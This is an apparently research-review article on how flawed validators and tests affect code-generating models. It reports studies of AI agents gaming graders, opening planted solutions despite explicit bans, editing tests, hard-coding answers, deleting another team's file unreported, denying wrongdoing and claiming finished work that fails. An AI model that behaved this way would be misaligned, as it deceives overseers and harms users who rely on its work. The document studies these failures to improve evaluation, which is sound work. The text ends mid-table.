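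Let $p$ be the share of programs with a given feature when the model believes that the grader prefers the feature and the other party prefers the opposite. Let $q$ be the share when these preferences are swapped. The measure is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The value is positive when beliefs about the grader have more influence than beliefs about the other party, and about zero when they have equal influence. The logarithm keeps the measure useful when a feature is already very common or very rare.

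They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, which covered three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints in every pairing that included it. The other pairings changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on more realistic agent tasks.

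Coding style is harmless, so they repeated the experiment with honesty. In one test, the agent must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish the job. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership preferred honesty. With the preferences swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the measure above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2.

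The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. The belief that the grader rewards completion therefore did not make it less honest, but the belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

The link to flawed validators is clearest in two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained with unit tests as the reward, and which had learned to edit the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, beliefs about the grader shifted the use of one coding feature by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 points after it. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mention test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than editing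 tests.

Some models also write about graders in their reasoning unprompted. OpenAI and Apollo earlier found that such reasoning became more common over the o3 run. In evaluations designed to elicit it, the early and late checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of cases but directed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%, so reading the reasoning would miss some of the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues summarise related observations from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

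The rise over training was seen in a single run of one model family, on mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents could also change a model in unintended ways, but these side effects would explain the result only if they grew over training, and mainly in the pairings with the grader. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they show what reinforcement learning did before OpenAI tried to correct it, and the released o3 may have behaved differently.

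### Traps for released agents

Outsiders can test a released agent, but they usually can't see the rewards that trained it. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, an early collection of cases in which models cheated on their tasks. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a faster version of a program, but it searched the running process for the answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned that. o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts on one set of research tasks and in less than 1% on a larger set of software tasks. It could read the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

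METR found these cases by inspecting attempts after the fact, which takes a lot of work and judgement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) instead plants a shortcut in each task, so that its use can be detected automatically. It adds a folder named `admin` to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench, which include recovering a damaged database and cracking a password-protected archive. The folder contains the reference solution and the tests, as though somebody had left them there by mistake, and software in the environment records every access to these files.

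Five agents each attempted all the tasks with five versions of the prompt. The first version contained no warning. The second said that the environment might contain a vulnerability and told the agent to avoid it. The third mentioned a possible information leak, the fourth told the agent not to open solutions or tests, and the fifth named the folder. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

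| Agent's model | No warning | General warning | Possible leak | No solutions or tests | Folder named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic case, since developers who knew about a leak would remove it. It roughly halved the rate for four agents but left it between 11.8% and 25.0%. Gemini's rate went up. With one run per task, the increase could be chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped with Gemini. Even when the prompt named the folder, Gemini opened the files in 14 of 86 runs. In one run under that prompt, after executing the solution and test scripts, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban covered only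 reading them.

Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds on reward hacking, because the software detects only the shortcuts they planted. But the rates without a warning could also overstate the problem, because a note in the folder explains what the files are for without forbidding anyone to open them, and an agent may come across them while looking around. Half of the first accesses under the general warning came in the first quarter of a run. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. A user might be satisfied with that. The rates under explicit bans are better evidence of agents ignoring instructions.

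The agents are not being trained during these tests, so their shortcuts are, strictly speaking, specification gaming. The Qwen results make it plausible that the agents learned these shortcuts through reward hacking in training, but the tests show only what the finished agent does.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The widest published spread in reward hacking between models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

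*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

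That is careless and harmful, but it is a different failure from returning stored answers to pass a test. A developer who wants to know how a flawed test suite affected training would need a separate rate for each. Someone choosing an agent will care about both, so a single average is more useful to them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, where an agent has to find a hidden piece of text within set limits. It counted any action outside the task's scope or against an explicit rule as cheating. A language model read the full record of each run and labelled it. AISI revised this detector several times to reduce false alarms, but it may still miss cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

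Every model that Britain's AI safety institute tested for cheating attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be chance. When asked afterwards, most models would not admit to doing anything wrong. Common methods included searching for solutions online and attacking systems outside the target, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

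### One model, four rates

Several of these tests included GPT-5.6 Sol. Roth and colleagues also ran it, along with three of their other models, on two existing benchmarks for reward hacking. ImpossibleBench contains tests that contradict the task's specification, so an agent can pass them only by ignoring it. EvilGenie has programming problems where agents can hard-code answers or edit the tests.

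| Test | What counts as cheating | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Passing a test that contradicts the specification | Between 78% and 100% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no warning | Opening the planted solution or tests | 34.5% |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Leaving the task's scope or breaking a rule | 12.6% |
| EvilGenie | Gaming the tests of a programming problem | At most 2% |

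A model's cheating rate is therefore meaningless without the name of the test. Even the ranking of models can change from test to test. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR's pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. With METR's standard agent software, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested, although its rate in the AISI tests was unremarkable.

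The detectors contribute to these differences. A file watcher records every access to a planted file and nothing else. A language model can recognise many kinds of cheating, but it misses some cases and flags some honest work, and changing its instructions can change the measured rate even when the agent stays the same. The Qwen monitor works from a list of known patterns. These three detectors could give quite different rates for the same attempts.

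A low rate of cheating may also mean that the agent recognises the test. When Højmark and colleagues described in the prompt a conflict between the grader and the user, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and submitted the code that the user would want. Partly to avoid this, they changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning. Outsiders who test a released agent can rarely fine-tune it, so they can't easily tell an agent that has stopped cheating from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

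The cause of the behaviour is the hardest thing for outsiders to establish, because developers seldom disclose the tasks, validators and rewards used to train a released model. The Decoder reports the institute's view that cheating depends substantially on how developers trained a model, including its alignment training, as well as on how capable it is. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% could come from better validators, later training against cheating, or a greater ability to recognise tests, and the rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

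## Trials of held-out and hidden checks

Developers who cannot compute a program's true score can still compare its training score with its results on tests that were not used in training. The extra MBPP tests allowed this comparison for the models that Zhang trained on the original tests, and the control predictors allowed it for generated molecules. The method works only while the results of the new tests do not reach the generator. Developers use "hidden" and "held-out" for tests that differ greatly in how much their results reach the generator.

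### What each use of a test gives away

If a generator is rewarded for passing tests it cannot see, it cannot copy the expected answers out of the prompt. It can still learn to exploit a gap in the tests from the reward alone. The program with the set bug, for example, earns its reward whether or not the model has seen the lists in the suite.

Developers also use tests to choose among a model's checkpoints. These tests don't change the model's weights, but choosing the highest score favours checkpoints that were lucky on those problems. Suppose 20 checkpoints each solve 70% of all possible problems, and a developer compares them on a sample of 200. Each score has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the highest of 20 independent scores would average about 76%. Checkpoints from one run tend to fail on the same problems, which makes the overestimate smaller in practice, but the winning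 score is still too high on average.

A strictly held-out check only measures the finished model. The table compares the three uses by how much information each can pass on, counting a pass-or-fail verdict as at most one bit.

| Use of the tests | Who acts on the result | Most information passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The training algorithm, after every rollout | 128,000 bits in 500 steps of 256 rollouts |
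| Choice of checkpoint | The developers, once | 4.3 bits for a choice among 20 |
| Final measurement | Nobody who can still change the model | None |

These are upper limits, since many verdicts are predictable and give the algorithm little information. The last row also depends on what people do afterwards. If a team sees a poor final score, changes its training recipe and measures the next model on the same problems, it is using those problems for selection.

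### Patches that passed and were wrong

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem before language models could write useful code. Tools such as GenProg took a faulty program and its test suite, tried many small edits, and reported any edit that made all the tests pass. These tools trained no model, so any exploitation of the tests came from selecting edits that passed. GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

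Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the 414 patches behind that result and found that 304 gave wrong output on the tests they had supposedly passed. Many test scripts checked only whether the program had exited without an error code. For bugs in the PHP language, the harness used the patched copy of PHP to run a test script written in PHP, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a success.

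That left 110 patches that really passed. Qi and colleagues judged each one in context and wrote a new test to expose the fault in every patch they considered wrong. Only 5 were correct, and these covered 2 of the 105 bugs. Of the 110, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Often the suite had one test that triggered the bug and no other test of the same feature, so removing the feature satisfied the suite. In an image library, the patches removed a faulty overflow check and reopened a security hole. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg.

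They then corrected the test scripts, added the new tests and reran GenProg wherever it had produced a wrong patch. It found 13 more patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. The stronger suite blocked the wrong patches but didn't lead to any correct ones, probably because GenProg's edits could seldom express a correct fix. A later tool could express correct fixes for 20 of the bugs, and GenProg could express only 3 of those fixes. A model trained with GRPO likewise learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails.

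### A second suite, written in advance

Qi and colleagues wrote their tests after seeing the patches, which suits a search for faults but does not measure how well a typical patch works on inputs chosen without reference to it. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, prepared two test suites for each exercise before any repair began. They collected 998 faulty student programs from six exercises in an introductory C course. The instructor had written one suite for each exercise from the assignment text. Smith and colleagues generated the other with KLEE, an automatic test generator, and added tests by hand where needed to cover every branch of the instructor's solution.

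GenProg and a second tool, TrpAutoRepair, repaired the programs using the instructor's tests, and the other suite was held out to score the patches. Every accepted patch passed all the instructor's tests, but with either tool the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests before repair, the tools were more likely to break its other behaviour than to improve it.

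The results were much worse when the suites swapped roles. One exercise asks for the middle of three numbers. Using the KLEE suite, GenProg produced a program that, apart from some ties, returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the suite's six tests, with the numbers 2, 0 and 1, triggers this behaviour, and its correct answer happens to be the third number. On the instructor's test with 6, 2 and 8, the repaired program returns 8, whereas the student's original program correctly returned 6.

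The students had worked under conditions much like those of a generator with hidden reward tests. The grading system showed them how many tests they had passed but not the tests themselves, and their grade depended on that number. Their programs also did worse on the held-out suite, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the tools. Some of these failures were surely ordinary beginners' mistakes. But a student with a full score had no reason to look for remaining mistakes, so even the count alone affected which programs became the final versions. The instructor's solutions are only 13 to 24 lines long, and the percentages may be quite different for large software.

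### How a held-out set wears out

Developers seldom write a new test suite for each model. They reuse the old one, usually after making changes in response to its earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) addresses the risk of this reuse.

Suppose a held-out set has $n$ examples and a team measures $k$ models on it. If the team fixes all the models in advance, the largest error in the measured scores grows like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, up to constants. If it chooses each model after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 1,000 examples and 100 models, this gives

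$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{1000}} \approx 0.07 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{100}{1000}} \approx 0.32.$$

The formulas leave out constants, so the 32-point figure can't be used to correct a real score. They show how much faster the possible error grows when each choice depends on earlier results.

Choosing changes by their held-out score can raise that score without improving the model, as an example with random guesses shows. Suppose the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions come from coin flips, so that no model can do better than 50% on new ones. If 100 models guess at random, the best will score about 54% by luck. Now suppose someone reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question. Every model now scores at least 50% on these questions, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. The combined model scores about 60%,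 although it would still score about 50% on new questions. A team does something similar, though less efficiently and unintentionally, when it keeps every change that raises its held-out score and drops every change that lowers it.

One remedy is to limit how often anyone can query the held-out set, and another is to report scores less precisely. An exact score on 1,000 problems has 1,001 possible values and can carry up to about 10 bits of information, while a score rounded to the nearest five percentage points has 21 possible values and can carry at most 4.4 bits.

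The 2015 paper combines both ideas in an algorithm called Thresholdout. The user can see the training data but can query the held-out data only through the algorithm. For each query, the algorithm compares the average result on the two sets. If the averages roughly agree, it returns the training average, which tells the user little about the held-out data beyond that agreement. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

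Thresholdout could work well for a team that compares a few hundred models. It is a poor fit for a reward, because a training run needs many thousands of verdicts and would soon use up the budget. The rates above describe the worst case, and a team that isn't trying to raise its score by any means may lose far less. Thresholdout protects against the accidents of one sample, but not against a fault shared by every example in the held-out set.

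### Renaming the trains

Another option is to change the tasks so that a memorised answer stops working. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did this with logic puzzles about trains. The model receives descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a rule that explains the labels. If train0 has a red car and goes east while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The ordinary checker applies the model's answer to the given trains and compares the labels, so it also accepts an answer that only states that train0 goes east.

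A second check renames all the trains and cars without changing their colours or other attributes, then applies the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes only the ordinary check. Some shortcuts were disguised. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote an answer in the form of a rule, but its condition just listed individual cars.

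Across 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 368. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest. Of the 498 shortcuts taken by all models combined, 458 were on the harder half of the puzzles.

Helff and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but their comparison only partly supports this. The eight models without such training took no shortcuts, but neither did two of the three Olmo models that had it, and the training methods of the OpenAI models are presumed rather than known. Two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model provide stronger evidence. The original took no shortcuts, while a version with longer RLVR training took 13.

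The training experiment gives the best evidence. It trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the check on renamed puzzles. The maximum reward was 10. In the copy rewarded by the ordinary checker, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

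In the run with the ordinary reward, the renamed puzzles were a held-out check, and they revealed a problem that the reward had not detected. In the other run they were the reward, so no independent check remained. The small gap shows that the model did not rely on listing names, but it cannot rule out shortcuts that both checks accept. For example, the model could describe each eastbound train by its full combination of colours and other attributes. Renaming does not change these, so the answer would pass both checks without capturing the pattern. Helff and colleagues also ran each condition only once, on one kind of puzzle.

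### Features alone and in combination

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses far larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a data-format parser, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of 110,000 lines. A coding agent receives a specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. The held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification calls for such combinations, and the reference version passes both suites.

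Zhao and colleagues tested the agents without training them. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code, using the visible tests as a guide. The researchers then measured the gap, which is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out ones.

Almost every agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores, which reflects bad runs rather than typical ones, grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Code size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The worst-case gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines.

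Length may not be the only cause of the trend. The short tasks have 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, although the long programs have about nine times as much code. Each test therefore has to cover far more of the program, and the number of possible interactions between features grows even faster than the code. The trend shows what happens when programs grow and their test suites do not, which is probably common in practice, but not that an agent is more inclined to cheat on a long task.

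Much of the gap between visible and held-out test scores came from incomplete work. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap reward hacking, but they agree that this failure was not deliberate and that deliberate exploits were rare.

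One agent, asked to write a C compiler, ran an existing compiler on the visible test programs, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones, but the search discarded it because the lookup program had a higher visible score. Selecting by held-out score would have kept the real compiler, but the developers would then have needed a third test suite for an unbiased final score.

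Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. As with GenProg, richer tests helped only where the agent could write the correct program.

### Altering public tests

The official test suites for many programming languages and protocols are public, so a model may have seen the expected answers during training. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) changes the tests to address this. Its benchmark has 69 tasks in which an agent develops one codebase over 5 to 15 steps, such as moving an interpreter from one version of a language to the next. At many steps the agent can run some public tests, but hidden tests usually decide whether it passes.

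One task is to write software that executes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Each official test specifies account balances, a limit on computation called gas, and the correct result. Zeng and colleagues also grade the software on versions with different balances and gas limits, whose expected results the agent has never seen. A program that stored the official answers would fail these. In tasks about speed, the grading software generates new inputs each time and uses separate ones to check the output and to time the code. Fresh inputs also make a held-out set less likely to lose its value with repeated use, since an agent cannot tune its code to a fixed sample.

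Altering a test takes more care than renaming a train, because a new name leaves the right answer unchanged, while a new balance can change it. Someone then has to work out the new answer, usually by running a reference program, and any mistake in that program carries over to the altered test.

In one example from the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout engine that passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, the elements that text flows around. The public suite had only 2 tests of float layout, while the hidden suite had 22. Tests that agents write for themselves are a poor substitute for a fuller suite, because an agent that misreads the specification makes the same mistake in its tests. When agents reported a step as complete and mentioned no problems, the step still failed the hidden tests 57% of the time. In successful runs, agents were more likely to have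 compared their output with something independent, such as another implementation.

These results support the use of hidden tests in general. They provide less evidence about altered tests, because Zeng and colleagues do not report how many programs passed the official tests but failed the altered versions.

### Mistakes that both suites share

A large gap between visible and hidden scores is a warning, but a small gap can mean that both suites miss the same bugs. This can easily happen with the set bug, because Python returns a small set of whole numbers in ascending order if they all lie between 0 and 7. If the author of a second suite also prefers small numbers, the buggy function may pass every test in both suites, however many there are.

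Zhao and colleagues found a much larger example in Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its development relied on a public suite of more than 900 C programs, all of which it handles correctly. They tried it on only one SpecBench task, the C compiler task, where it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from tests in which a compiler should reject an invalid program, such as one that passes three values to a function with two parameters. Claude's compiler accepted many such programs. The public suite contains only valid programs, so the developers could have held back half of it and still missed the fault.

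Even the 83.3% probably overstates how well the compiler does on unseen tests. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 come from the same public suite, so they were not held out for this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed about 66% of the other 149.

Shared reference solutions cause the same problem. Any further MBPP tests generated from the faulty reference solution for counting capital letters would repeat its mistake. The two suites in the study by Smith and colleagues were created by different methods, but both relied on the instructor's solution for the correct output. A mistake in that solution would have affected both the repairs and their evaluation, and more tests from either suite would not have revealed it.

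## Trials of combining different validators

A second validator helps only if it rejects some of the bad outputs that the first one accepts. How much it helps depends on how often both are wrong about the same outputs and how the harness combines their results.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose two validators each accept 5% of bad programs and reject 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. If the harness requires both to accept a program, it accepts only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of bad programs, but rejects 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of good ones. If it requires only one acceptance, it rejects just 1% of good programs but accepts 9.75% of bad ones. With graded scores, taking the minimum works like requiring both, because a program needs a high score from each validator to get a high combined score.

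Averaging the two validators' verdicts gives a program half the reward when they disagree. The mean reward is then 0.05 for bad programs and 0.9 for good ones, the same as with a single validator, but the rewards vary less. The difference between these means, 0.85, corresponds to Youden's index $J$. Requiring both validators to accept gives a $J$ of about 0.81, so averaging is slightly better for training when errors are random.

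The order reverses when the generator has learned a trick that always gets incorrect programs past one of the validators. Suppose one program in a group of eight uses the trick and gets a reward of 0.5, while the other seven fail both checks. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the trick gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had received the full reward. If one of the other programs is correct and gets a reward of 1, the trick's advantage falls to about +0.90, which still reinforces it. If the harness rewards only programs that both validators accept, the trick gets no reward in either case.

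Requiring programs to pass both validators helps much less when the validators make the same mistakes. If each validator wrongly accepts 5% of bad programs and their errors are independent, 0.25% of bad programs pass both. If the second validator instead accepts half of the bad programs that the first accepts, 2.5% pass both, ten times as many. Auditing each validator separately would not reveal the difference, because each accepts 5% of bad programs in both cases.

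### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Software engineers once hoped that the versions would fail independently. Some also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating agreement as proof that the output was correct, which makes each version a validator for the other.

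Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

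Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. At these failure rates, two or more programs would fail together on about 126 inputs if their errors were independent. They did so on 1,255 inputs, and eight programs failed at once on two of those. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. If errors were independent, that pair would be expected to fail together on 0.3 inputs.

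Some of the shared mistakes came from geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and at least two students checked for only one of these angles. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that programs share faults because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or because compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

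Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other problems. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment shows that assuming independence can greatly overstate the value of extra versions, but not that extra versions are useless.

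### Nine judges and about two votes

Language models acting as judges have a similar problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

Kohli then measured how closely the errors of each pair of judges matched, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the $k$ actual ones:

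$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Even on the 319 pairs where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, about the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a developer would need correct answers to identify that judge.

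Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the overlap in errors may come from ambiguous sentences, since panels of ten people also provided only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But Kohli found that difficulty explained at most 13.5% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

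These judges were classifying sentences, and newer models have since replaced several of them. When they compared pairs of chatbot responses, a task closer to providing a reward, the panel provided 1.99 effective votes. More sophisticated weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a better result, in which modelling the judges' shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither study used its panel to train a generator.

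### Ensembles of reward models

Combined rewards have been studied for longer in training on human preferences. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model supplied the true score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a constant times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

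Suppose four of the models give a bad answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a good answer 1.5. The bad answer has the higher average, 2 against 1.5, but the good answer has the higher minimum, 1.5 against 1. The good answer also has the higher penalised average. The bad answer's scores have a variance of 4, so a constant of 0.5 reduces its reward from 2 to 0, while the good answer's stays at 1.5 because its scores are identical.

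When the ensemble chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the true score never declined under the minimum or the penalised average, even with a quarter of the training labels wrong. It did decline under the plain average when labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules prevented a decline only when combined with a small penalty on drift. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

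Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used preferences from real people in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic about ensembles. They compared ensembles of models that shared their initial pretraining with ensembles of models pretrained separately. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model rated the summaries chosen by a separately pretrained ensemble above those of the original model 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found that using the ensemble's minimum score generally worked less well than the other rules for combining scores.

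They also found five kinds of reward hacking that even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent. For example, only about 8% of the answers in one preference dataset were lists, but the trained generator wrote lists about half the time. On another task, its summaries doubled in length. All the ensemble members overrated these features, so no way of combining their scores would have exposed the problem.

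*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since explained both results mathematically. A larger ensemble brings the generator closer to the one the true reward would produce if the members' errors average out to zero, but if the members share a bias, the generator converges on whatever the biased average favours.

### Attacking the program

If validators that examine the same material tend to make the same mistakes, a validator that examines something else may be more useful. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a validator for security, called FALCON. A language model acts as the attacker and writes probes, short scripts that call the program with hostile inputs. FALCON runs the probes in an isolated environment and judges the trace, a record of what the program did.

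For the hotel website described earlier, a probe could enter `0 OR 1=1` as the maximum price and record the query sent to the database. If that input appears in the text of the query instead of in a separate parameter, the program is open to SQL injection. The attacker can run this test without working out which rooms a correct program would return.

A badly written probe can create a false alarm, for instance by replacing the search function with its own unsafe version. FALCON therefore discards any probe that redefines its target or performs the dangerous operation itself. After running a probe, it also checks that the target caused the recorded event. In tests on large code repositories, these checks removed 11.4% of 24,515 probes.

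FALCON treats certain crashes, such as memory errors, as violations. It then applies 21 hand-written detectors for signs such as a planted secret in the program's output. A language model reads the trace only if neither step settles the verdict. FALCON applies the strict rule to its own probes, so a single violation fails the program.

On traces with known answers, the crash check and detectors missed 2.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 2.3% of safe traces. These error rates do not cover untried attacks. The strongest attacker exposed a violation on 20.2% of tasks with one probe per task and on 40.3% when asked for 10 to 20 probes, so finding no violation with a few probes is weak evidence of safety.

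Le and colleagues first used FALCON to help a trained model repair its code. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for 119 tasks and revised them over five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback. Hidden tests then checked whether the programs worked and were secure. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Source of feedback | Programs it considers secure | Programs that work and are secure |
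|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| Static analyser (CodeQL) | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model that reads the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attacker that also writes the expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The last row is especially informative because that attacker also ran the programs. But it had to predict the correct output for each attack, and a wrong prediction could lead the model to break good code. On 186 tasks in large repositories, between 12% and 21% of patches met the security criteria without FALCON's feedback, and the feedback raised that share by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

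### Execution evidence as a reward

The same study provides the most direct evidence on combining validators in training. Le and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Half the reward came from unit tests and half from a security score. The security score came from REAL's static analyser, SecCodePRM (a model trained to score the security of code) or FALCON, or was the average of two of these scores. For 164 held-out tasks, the table gives the percentage of generated programs that passed both the functional and the security tests.

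| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.75 | 57.13 |
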